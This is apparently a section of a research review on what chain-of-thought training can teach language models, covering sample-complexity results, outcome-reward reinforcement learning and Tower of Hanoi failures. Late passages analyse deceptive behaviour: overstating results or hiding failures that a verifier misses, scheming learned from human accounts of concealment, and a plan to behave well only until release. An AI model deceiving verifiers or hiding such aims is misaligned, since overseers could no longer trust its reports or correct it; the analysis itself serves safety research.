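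Parity is a single family of functions, but *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up a general framework. It treats a language model as a rule for producing the next token. The model applies this rule $T$ times, and the last token is its answer. The learner sees either inputs with their answers or inputs with complete chains, and in both cases is tested only on the final answer.

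The number of examples a learner needs depends on how varied the possible rules are. One measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Another is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing examples one at a time. The first three rows below show how the number of examples grows, ignoring its dependence on the required accuracy and confidence.

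| Property of the one-step rules | Answers only | Steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| There are $N$ of them | $\log N$ | $\log N$ |
| Their VC dimension is $v$ | $vT$ | $v \log T$ |
| Their Littlestone dimension is $\ell$ | $\ell \log T$ | $\ell \log T$ or better |
| Fitting a rule to one-step examples is fast | Learning may be intractable | Learning is fast |

The second row comes from counting how many different ways the rules can behave on the training data. On $M$ inputs, rules with VC dimension $v$ can behave in at most $(eM/v)^v$ ways, and the number of examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of this count. With steps shown, $m$ chains of length $T$ contain $mT$ texts to which the rule was applied, and the learner knows all of them. With answers only, the learner doesn't know which tokens came in between. There are up to $2^T$ possibilities for each input if tokens are 0 or 1, so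 the counts are

$$\left(\frac{e\,mT}{v}\right)^{v} \text{ with steps shown,} \qquad \left(\frac{e\,m2^T}{v}\right)^{v} \text{ with answers only.}$$

The logarithm turns $T$ into $\log T$ and $2^T$ into $T$. For $v = 10$ and a chain of 1,000 tokens, the first gives roughly 100 examples and the second roughly 10,000, ignoring constants. Joshi and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules the linear growth is unavoidable.

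However, the bound in the first row limits how much this matters in practice. A network with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each needs a number of examples at most proportional to $bP$, however long the chain. The computation in the last row is the bigger obstacle, and Joshi and colleagues call this gap "perhaps the biggest advantage" of training on chains.

One example is a rule that takes a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold. If the learner is given the chains, each token provides one linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming can solve these inequalities efficiently. If it is given only the answers, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than chance, assuming that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption follows from the security of common encryption methods such as RSA.

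Learning the threshold rule is hard in a stronger sense than learning parity, which a model with a code interpreter can do from answers alone. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no program a model could write would efficiently recover the rule from answers in the general case.

### Refinements from 2026

Later, in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that when the steps are shown, the number of examples needed does not depend on the chain length $T$ at all, as long as the VC dimension is finite. When only the answers are shown, that number can grow with $T$ at almost any rate from constant to linear, depending on the set of rules. They also showed that no single measure of the rules can both predict when the growth will be slower than linear and bound that growth.

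Their bound for chains includes a constant that can be far larger than the VC dimension. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removes that constant. It shows that learning to reproduce a whole chain without error takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one token. Li's learner is impractical because it has to reconsider all possible chains for every new question.

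In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) achieve the same rate for two-symbol alphabets with a simple method. They train several models on random resamples of the data and use a vote among the models to choose each token. Any one model may make an error somewhere in a long chain, but at each step most of them are right. For 95% confidence, their formula requires 16 models for chains of 1,000 tokens and 26 for chains of a million tokens.

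For transformers, some dependence on length remains. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) proves a lower bound that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, even when the learner sees every step. The proof uses long chains in which the model first writes out a lookup table that is the same whatever the answer, then reads the answer from it in one final step. The learner can infer almost nothing from such a chain about how the model chose the entry.

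All these counts assume that the learner is given the chains and that some rule in the set produced every chain without error. They measure how much the steps help a learner that already has them, but not how hard the steps are to obtain.

### Which scratchpads help

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask what a model has to write in its scratchpad, the space for its intermediate steps. They define a task's *globality degree* as the smallest number of input tokens that together give noticeable information about the answer, beyond what the count of each token gives. For a parity of $k$ bits, with $k$ at most half the input, the degree is $k$, because any $k-1$ of the bits reveal nothing about the answer.

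The main example is a set of arrows between $2n$ points, which form either one large cycle or two cycles of $n$ points each. The task is to determine whether one point leads to another. Any $n-1$ arrows look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached 7.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to beat chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They call this limit the globality barrier. They prove that training fails for a variant of the cycle task, under technical conditions on the gradients.

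For the same variant, they prove that training still fails if the model has a scratchpad but no labels for what to write in it. An "educated" scratchpad, which comes with labels for useful steps, can remove the barrier. Suppose the arrows are A→C, C→E, E→A and B→D, D→F, F→B, and the question is whether A leads to B. The labels follow the arrows from A to C, then to E and back to A without reaching B, so the answer is no. With these labels, each step depends on about three tokens, and transformers learn the task easily.

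A model trained on correct steps can still learn the wrong rule. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on paths of 6 arrows and tested it on paths of 12, in graphs of the same size. It was perfect on the shorter paths but failed on the longer ones. An "inductive" scratchpad fixed this by letting the model see only the question and its latest step, so it had to learn one rule and repeat it.

The amount of work in each step also matters. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers needed about 60,000 training iterations to learn to add four three-digit numbers without a scratchpad. They needed 10,000 when they grouped the digits by place value before writing the final sum, and 1,000 when they also wrote the total for each place. More training may not make up for a poor format. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026)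 reports that multiplication and division stayed at 8% accuracy after 20 times as much training, while addition and subtraction reached 100%.

### Easier problems in place of labelled steps

An ordered set of problems can sometimes replace labels for the intermediate steps. For parity, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, start with inputs in which only the first bit varies, then let the second vary, and so on. After each stage, the network keeps its final internal values as an extra input for the next. It can then get the new parity by combining the old one with a single bit. Trained this way with only final answers as labels, networks learned parity, multi-digit addition and whether one point in a graph leads to another.

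This is the best counterexample here to the claim that someone must write out the steps. But the order of the problems still provides part of the decomposition, and the trainer has to control which inputs the network sees. The steps the network learns are also latent reasoning, so a monitor could not read them.

### Steps that the model no longer needs

Step supervision also weakens the second line of the per-pass hardness argument, the claim that no feasible training can put $f$ in the weights. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity with the steps shown, then learn to give the answer immediately as training removes the written steps a few at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a similar process, in which padding gradually replaces the steps and the computation moves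 into the network's internal values.

The theorems about learning parity from answers alone don't apply to a model whose training included the steps. A developer who doesn't know whether a model's training ever included the steps therefore can't use these theorems to conclude that the model is unable to compute $f$ without writing them out.

### Where the steps come from

Human writing supplies many steps that weren't written to train models, such as worked examples in textbooks and programmers' explanations of their code. But much published work leaves out the process that led to its results. Hanneke and colleagues compare learning from polished proofs with watching a mathematician try examples and abandon approaches. A model trained on finished proofs is learning from text that is closer to answers than to chains of thought.

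Developers can also collect worked solutions on purpose. Wies and colleagues describe data sets of school mathematics problems whose solutions include intermediate calculations. They also cite an experiment by Nye and colleagues on adding eight-digit numbers, in which accuracy rose from about 35% to over 99% when the training data included the intermediate steps. Gatmiry and colleagues note that writing such solutions takes time and expertise. It is also impossible for problems that nobody knows how to solve.

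Programs and other models can produce steps with less effort, as they did for Malach and colleagues. The difficulty of finding the steps is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first appears, because once one model finds them, its text can be used to train others.

For scheming, what human writing already contains matters more than the cost of new data. Human writing does not list the partial parities of a secret subset, because the writers did not know the subset. But novels, histories and court records do describe how people hid their aims, what they expected others to believe and when they chose to act. A safety argument based on missing steps would have to identify a part of scheming that such accounts leave out and that a model could not work out for itself.

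## Can training on final answers alone find the steps?

Training on final answers alone sometimes finds useful steps. The result depends on how often the model already reaches a correct answer by chance, and on whether getting one step right makes a correct answer more likely. If the right steps are as hard to find as the third view holds, a model trained this way should fail on problems whose solutions nobody has written out. Those who think that written steps or tools remove the limit expect the model to work out useful steps if it has room to write, but neither prediction holds in general.

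### One reward for a whole chain

In outcome-only training, the model writes a chain of steps and an answer, and a program called a verifier checks only the answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers also call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, and solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the score

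$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \epsilon},$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens of a solution more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative. If two of eight solutions are correct, those two score about 1.73 and the other six about −0.58.

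Every token in a solution gets the same score. If two mistakes happen to cancel out and the solution is marked correct, training strengthens both. Training also weakens all ten steps of a wrong solution in which only one step was bad.

Over many solutions these errors can average out, because good steps should turn up more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones. But that requires some correct solutions. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. If each step is right 80% of the time and one wrong step ruins the answer, about 1.2% of 20-step solutions are correct, and roughly half of all groups of 64 contain at least one correct solution. With 100 steps, only about one group in 77 million does.

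A process reward avoids this problem by scoring each step separately. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such rewards are harder to collect, and easier for a model to exploit if the scoring is badly designed. Like step supervision, they also require someone or something that can judge the steps.

### The task-advantage ratio

Correct answers may reveal little about the steps, even when they are common. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study this problem with a simplified language model that already has a fixed set of skills, called tasks. Each task turns the text so far into one new token. The model picks one task at each step, and training changes only how likely it is to pick each one, so the model can already carry out every step and only has to learn their order.

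Let $A_{s,j}$ be the event that the model picks task $j$ at step $s$, and let $V = 1$ mean that the verifier accepts the answer. The *task-advantage ratio* is

$$\rho_{s,j} = \frac{P(V = 1 \mid A_{s,j})}{P(V = 1 \mid \text{not } A_{s,j})}.$$

It compares the model's success rate when it picks the task with its success rate when it picks something else. Barzilai and colleagues prove that one round of training changes the task's logit, the number that the network converts into a probability, by an average of

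$$\eta\gamma^2 \cdot P(A_{s,j} \mid V = 1) \cdot \bigl(1 - P(A_{s,j})\bigr) \cdot \left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho_{s,j}}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is a fixed constant. The next two factors affect only the size of the change. The last factor sets its direction. Training favours the task if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if below 1.

For example, suppose the model picks a task half the time, and succeeds 30% of the time with it and 20% without it. The ratio is 1.5, and the three factors after $\eta\gamma^2$ multiply to 0.1, which equals the task's share of accepted solutions (60%) minus its share of all solutions (50%). If the two success rates were equal, the shares would be equal, and training would not favour the task even if a full solution required it.

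### When partly right chains help

In many problems, a solution with one wrong step can still reach the correct answer. Barzilai and colleagues represent this by multiplying the chance of success by a number $\lambda_s$ below 1 for each wrong step $s$. If every $\lambda_s$ is 0.5, a chain with three wrong steps succeeds one time in eight. The ratio for the correct task is then $1/\lambda_s = 2$ at every step, however long the chain is.

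The advantage is the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. If the correct task has an advantage of at least $\alpha$ at every step and every other task has a ratio below 1, training finds the correct chain. For a chain of $S$ steps, the number of updates grows like $(1 + 1/\alpha)\,S^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so doubling the length of the chain takes roughly four times as many updates. The number of updates also rises steeply if the model initially picks one of the correct tasks very rarely.

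However, the theorem counts only updates, and each update can take many attempts because the model keeps trying until it has enough accepted solutions. If it starts by choosing evenly between two tasks at each step, and every $\lambda_s$ is 0.5, a 40-step chain passes about once in 100,000 attempts, and a 100-step chain about once in three trillion. The theorem shows that the rewards point in the right direction, but the first updates could take too many attempts to be practical, even though attempts succeed more often as training proceeds.

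### Parity without the steps

Parity has the opposite problem. Half of all answers are correct, but a correct answer gives almost no information about the steps. In Barzilai and colleagues' version, the bits are $+1$ or $-1$, and the model goes through all $d$ bits in order, either multiplying each one into a running product or ignoring it. The final product is its answer.

Suppose the model starts by choosing evenly between the two options. Even one wrong choice gives a different parity, and so an answer that is right only half the time. A correct choice at one bit therefore helps only if the other $d-1$ choices are also correct, which happens with probability $1/2^{d-1}$. The advantage is

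$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}}.$$

For $d = 20$, this is 1/524,288. Choosing correctly at one bit raises the success rate from 50% to about 50.0001%. Telling these rates apart takes roughly $2^{40}$ (a trillion) chains, and each additional bit quadruples that number. By the earlier gradient calculation, a network that answers immediately would need only about a million examples to detect the hidden subset. By this rough comparison, letting the model write a chain without showing it the right steps makes parity harder to learn.

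The model's initial probabilities matter a great deal. Suppose only two of the 20 bits are relevant and the model starts by ignoring each bit 90% of the time. For either relevant bit, the other 19 choices are all correct about 1.5% of the time. This raises the advantage from 1/524,288 to about 1/67, which is large enough to detect with tens of thousands of chains.

Barzilai and colleagues think an exponentially small advantage is unlikely in the reasoning problems people give to language models, because wrong steps there usually make success less likely.

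### Starting above or below one third

Outcome-only training can also move a model away from the right steps. In Barzilai and colleagues' example, the prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model adds two more digits. The verifier accepts two 1s after either prompt, but two 2s only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1s therefore succeeds every time, while always writing 2s succeeds half the time. The simplified model cannot use the prompt and writes a 1 with probability $p$ at each step.

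If the model writes a 1 at one step, it succeeds when the other digit is also 1, which has probability $p$. If it writes a 2, it succeeds when the other digit is 2 and the prompt is 1, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. The task-advantage ratio for writing a 1 is therefore $2p/(1-p)$, which exceeds 1 only if $p$ is above one third.

At $p = 0.4$, writing a 1 succeeds 40% of the time and writing a 2 succeeds 30% of the time, so training produces a model that is always correct. At $p = 0.3$, the rates are 30% and 35%, and training settles on the strategy that works half the time. Barzilai and colleagues prove that with very large batches, the starting probability alone determines which result occurs. In both cases, the model regularly uses the better strategy at first.

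Training on answers also does little to ensure that the written steps explain them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes chains that are easy to check but don't affect the answer from chains that affect the answer but leave out key steps. Adding rewards for being checkable and for affecting the answer improved both properties without reducing accuracy. A developer who wants to monitor a model's reasoning may therefore need to reward more than correct answers.

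### Two chains and a starting point

Barzilai and colleagues' theorem assumes the advantage as a property of the problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the advantage depends on the training examples. The input is a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of $n$ points each, plus a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the last point of that chain. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that end is the correct one.

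For example, the arrows might be C→F, A→D, F→B and D→E, with A as the starting point. A model that follows the arrows writes D and then E, the correct answer. Under the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer immediately for every $n$. A one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing out the points. It can also succeed very inefficiently, by wandering mostly backwards along the right chain until it happens to reach the end.

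Ran-Milo and colleagues prove two results about training on final answers:

- If a fixed share of the examples start within some constant distance of the end, the model learns to follow the arrows. The training time grows like $n^2$, and the model also succeeds from starting points it never saw in training.
- If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, training has almost no effect until its length is exponential in $n$.

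The difference arises because an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is by symmetry equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward gives no information about the steps before the jump. If the model jumps at one step in ten and otherwise moves forward, it arrives without jumping 81% of the time from two steps away, but only about 0.5% of the time from 50 steps away. At that distance, nearly all of its rewards are due to chance.

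The proofs cover a simplified one-layer transformer trained with exact gradients. The model must start out slightly more likely to move forward than backward, so training strengthens an ability it already has. The positive theorem requires every example to be either quite close to the end or quite far from it, but training also worked at distances in between in experiments.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on two real language models, using systems of arithmetic equations in which one variable depends on others. They measured difficulty by how much reasoning the answer requires, and rewarded the models only for the final answer and its format. One model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with about three billion weights. The other had a similar design but had learned only from worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind.

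| Starting model | Difficulty of test problems | Training on that difficulty only | Training on all levels up to it | Training on easier levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% (levels 1–10) |
| Model trained on worked solutions | 20 | 43.15% | 84.77% | 78.68% (levels 1–17) |

Training Qwen on problems no harder than level 10 gave much better results at level 15 than training it on level 15 problems. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because the loss had stopped improving. Ran-Milo and colleagues also kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget the same. Easy examples still helped, so the benefit did not come just from variety, although training on very easy problems alone failed.

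*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another multi-step task. If the problems cover a smooth range of difficulty, success at one level makes the next level learnable, even if no one orders the problems. If there are large gaps in difficulty, progress stalls for long periods and then jumps. The analysis leaves out planning and search, which are important for harder reasoning.

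### Reasoning as a search

In all these models, the right step at each point is fixed in advance, but a mathematician often doesn't know which step is right until several steps later. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) gives the example of proving that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ without common factors satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 6c^2$. Looking at remainders after division by 2 doesn't rule out a solution, because $a$ and $b$ could both be odd. One then goes back and tries 3, which is usually the only attempt a textbook would print. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and 3 cannot divide both $a$ and $b$, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0.

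Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore treat reasoning as a search through a tree of possible steps. Their proposed method, the Diligent Learner, trains a model to add a step, declare the problem solved, or return to an earlier step and try again. They prove that it works under two conditions:

- After any correct partial solution, the model can learn to produce a correct next step with probability at least $\gamma$, a constant that does not shrink as the chain gets longer. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in Barzilai and colleagues' formula.)
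- Once a wrong attempt has gone on long enough, the model can learn to recognise this and return to the last correct step.

The first condition is much weaker than requiring the model to know the right step. Suppose $\gamma = 0.2$ and solutions have fewer than 50 steps. A 40-step solution would come out right on the first try about once in $10^{28}$ attempts. With backtracking, the model needs at most

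$$B = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(T/\delta)}{\gamma} \right\rceil$$

tries at each step, where $T$ is the limit on length and $4\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. For $T = 50$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives 43 tries per step, at most 2,058 abandoned branches and at least a 96% chance of success.

With these numbers, the second condition allows the model to fail to return to the right place in at most one case in 50,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relax this by allowing it to go back too short a distance fairly often, since it can go back again. Going back too far must stay rare because it discards correct work.

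A graph with two rows illustrates the benefit of backtracking. The shortest route starts in one of the rows, and a hidden parity of the input bits determines which. After choosing a row, the model only has to follow edges of weight zero, but if it chose the wrong row, it finds no exit at the far end. With 20 such graphs joined together, a model that cannot backtrack has to guess 20 parities, and succeeds about once in a million attempts. A model that returns to the start of the current graph whenever it finds no exit needs at most 20 returns, and never has to learn the parity.

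This works because a wrong guess eventually becomes detectable. When the task is only to report a parity, the model always has at least a 50% chance of writing the correct next bit, which satisfies the first condition. But a wrong bit looks the same as a right one, so the model has no signal for when to go back.

The Diligent Learner needs worked solutions and a program that checks its attempts, not just final answers. Training begins with every step shown except the last, then hides the last two, and so on, so the model has to discover only one new step at a time. It learns to backtrack from its own failures. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a related method on a parity task where ordinary training fails because correct completions are exponentially rare. Revealing part of the solution reduces a three-bit parity to a two-bit one, which is much easier to learn.

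Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua see no good reason to expect backtracking to emerge from rewards on its own. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, give a case where it does. Their model has to find a target at the end of one of $W$ branches. Each branch has $K$ stages, each with $L$ parallel paths. Training on perfect routes never shows the model a dead end, so it wanders on the way back, and the time it needs grows like $W L^K$. Training that rewards reaching the target and penalises long routes teaches it to turn back directly, which reduces the time to about $WK$. For $W = K = 10$ and $L = 5$, $W L^K$ is about 98 million and $WK$ is 100.

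But Wei and Kim's model starts out knowing the map, and even random wandering eventually reaches the target, so it always gets some useful feedback. Their result shows that rewards can make a search efficient, but not that they can help a model whose search never succeeds. Only measurements on real models can show whether the probability of a correct next step stays above a constant as problems get longer.

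### The footholds that pretraining supplies

Optimists reply that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has already exposed a language model to many kinds of reasoning, and that developers can choose problems that range from easy to hard. Outcome-only training then has to strengthen useful patterns of reasoning, which is much easier than creating them from scratch.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show how this could work for parity. They trained transformers on strings of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples included the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of examples, the model still did no better than chance when it always chose the most likely next token, because it answered without writing out the running parity. But when it chose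 tokens at random according to their probabilities, it wrote out the running parity a quarter of the time, and those answers were correct.

Rewarding correct final answers quickly raised accuracy to 100%. Long answers make up 25% of all answers at first, but they are always correct, while short ones are correct half the time, so 40% of the correct answers are long. If training copies the correct answers, the share of long answers rises to 40%, then to 57%, 73% and 84%, with the odds doubling each round. The model switches to long answers once their share $p$ passes one third, because after a first symbol that fits both formats, continuing (probability $p$) is then more likely than stopping (probability $(1-p)/2$). The same comparison set the threshold in Barzilai and colleagues' example.

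Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for simpler models, with a reward that checks the written steps as well as the answer. It holds as long as the share of long examples, which show the steps, is not exponentially small in the number of bits. If one example in a million were long, about 20 doublings would make long answers as common as short ones, provided the model had learned from those few examples and each round included enough attempts. A behaviour that is extremely rare in the training data could therefore become the model's usual one.

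This does not contradict the parity result of Barzilai and colleagues, because the pretraining data contain the steps. Rewards make the model use a method more often that it had already learned from worked examples.

### The cost of going beyond the base model

Without such examples, the number of attempts training needs depends on how often the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) succeeds by chance. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a lower bound for methods that can only generate complete texts and check the outcome. In the worst case, if the base model produces an acceptable text once in $C$ attempts, any such method, however well designed, needs at least a number of checks proportional to $C$.

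Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, find a similar barrier when training adjusts only a model's final layer. Training needs few checks to improve on problems that the base model already solves with reasonable probability. On other problems, outcome-only training may need a number of checks that grows like $k^N$, where $N$ is the length of the answer and $k$ is the number of possible tokens. With 10 possible tokens and answers of 20 tokens, $k^N$ is $10^{20}$. If a process reward checks the answer after every token, the number of checks grows only in proportion to $N$ and, at worst, to $k$.

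Experiments on language models give mixed evidence. Barzilai and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts. With many attempts, however, the base models often solved more problems than the trained ones, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more likely. Barzilai and colleagues also cite experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned to combine skills from pretraining in new ways.

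Models can learn to combine familiar steps in new ways, so a developer who finds no complete example of a dangerous behaviour in the training data cannot conclude that training won't produce it. Qwen reached 91.6% on level-15 problems after reinforcement learning only on problems up to level 10. A model may have seen every part of a dangerous behaviour separately, and easier tasks may reward it for combining a few of them.

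The argument is stronger for a behaviour that, like parity, is useless unless every part is present. Outcome-only training is unlikely to find such a behaviour if the base model almost never produces all of it and partial versions earn no reward. But it is hard to confirm that a behaviour is this rare. If a developer samples a million responses and never sees it, the true rate could still be about three in a million, and a long training run may include many more than a million attempts.

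Deception seems to come in degrees. Slightly overstating a result or hiding a small failure can earn a higher reward if the verifier misses it, and training would then favour the steps that led to it. If the verifier usually catches such attempts, they lower the reward and training suppresses them. As in the example with the threshold of one third, the outcome could depend on how good the model already is, so training with the same verifier might suppress deception in a clumsy model but strengthen it in a more skilful one.

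A model's plan to behave well only until release doesn't change its rewards in training, so the plan has a task-advantage ratio of 1. Outcome-only training would neither strengthen nor remove it. Such training could still strengthen the abilities the plan requires, such as working out what a verifier checks, if those abilities help the model earn rewards on ordinary tasks.

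## Do long and unfamiliar problems still fail when the model writes its steps?

A model that has learned the right steps can still make mistakes when carrying them out, and a long problem has many steps where this can happen. Someone who defends the per-pass hardness argument could therefore accept that written steps make long computations possible in principle, but doubt that real models can finish them. Several experiments from 2023 to 2025 seemed to justify this doubt. Later work has separated the causes of failure, and some are fairly easy to remove.

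### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. Its chance of solving a $T$-step problem is then $p^T$. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that chance is about 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% for 10,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and calculate how long a task can be if the model is to complete it with probability $s$:

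$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, the length rises to about 693 steps, and with 99.99%, to about 6,931. The last two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the more accurate one can do tasks ten times as long.

Much of the research uses a puzzle called Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. A model would need an error rate of about 7 in 10 million moves to have an even chance of getting them all right.

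The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. A model that corrects some of its mistakes should do better than the formula predicts. A model will do worse than predicted if its errors become more common as the text gets longer.

### Steps that are too large

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues used an argument of this kind to explain why transformers do badly on problems with many dependent steps, such as multiplying long numbers. Multiplication is no longer such a clear example. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, although frontier models still can't do five-digit ones when they have to answer immediately.

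Written steps help only if the model can do each of them reliably. The small network in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, which had six layers and about 10.6 million weights, learned to split $983 \times 43$ into products such as $900 \times 40$. It had no trouble with the digit products or the zeros. But the format then required it to add all the products, up to nine of them, in one step, and it wrote 43,992 when the answer was 42,269. With that version of the training, it solved none of the multi-digit multiplications in the strict test.

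The paper concludes that a sum of nine numbers needs more depth than six layers provide. This may be wrong, since adding nine numbers in pairs takes only four rounds, and the network may have failed to learn that method. Either way, the model failed because one step was too large, not because the chain was too long, so writing out a running total would probably have helped.

### The collapse on Tower of Hanoi

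In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known evidence that reasoning models fail on longer problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to write a long chain-of-thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles whose size they could vary. Each model attempted each size 25 times, and a program checked every move. The main models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

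On the smallest puzzles, models that did not reason at length matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Close to that point, the models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference.

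A constant error rate per move does not fit these results. On eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, as it would with an error rate of 1.5% to 2% per move. But a model with that error rate would complete the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle only about half to two thirds of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed it. It also made its first mistake before move 50 on 12 disks, but got past move 100 on 10 disks. It seems that either each move was harder on the larger puzzles, or the model chose a worse method from the start.

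Random choice of tokens was not the main cause of the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks. With the usual random sampling, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

Comparing the puzzles suggests that familiarity matters. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, usually by about move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, whereas Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

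### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the experiment mistook models that could not or did not write out every move for models that could not solve the puzzles. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution fits within a 64,000-token limit only for puzzles of up to 12 disks. Lawsen also cites a replication in which a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

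This objection is sound for very large puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed Tower of Hanoi results for more than 12 disks. But it does not explain a collapse at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much they can write. That would explain solutions that stop too soon, but not the illegal or wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found near the start of the list.

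The objection to River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. They have withdrawn those cases too, but point out that accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. This kept output limits from affecting the result, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They made few illegal moves but often went back and forth between the same positions.

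Gemini's success on solvable River Crossing puzzles depended little on the number of moves. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst on puzzles with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute to how few valid solutions these puzzles have. A larger boat probably lets the model repeat one simple pattern, whereas the hard cases require a search.

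Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials their programs were nearly always correct. The models evidently knew the method, which suggests that they had trouble carrying it out step by step.

### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

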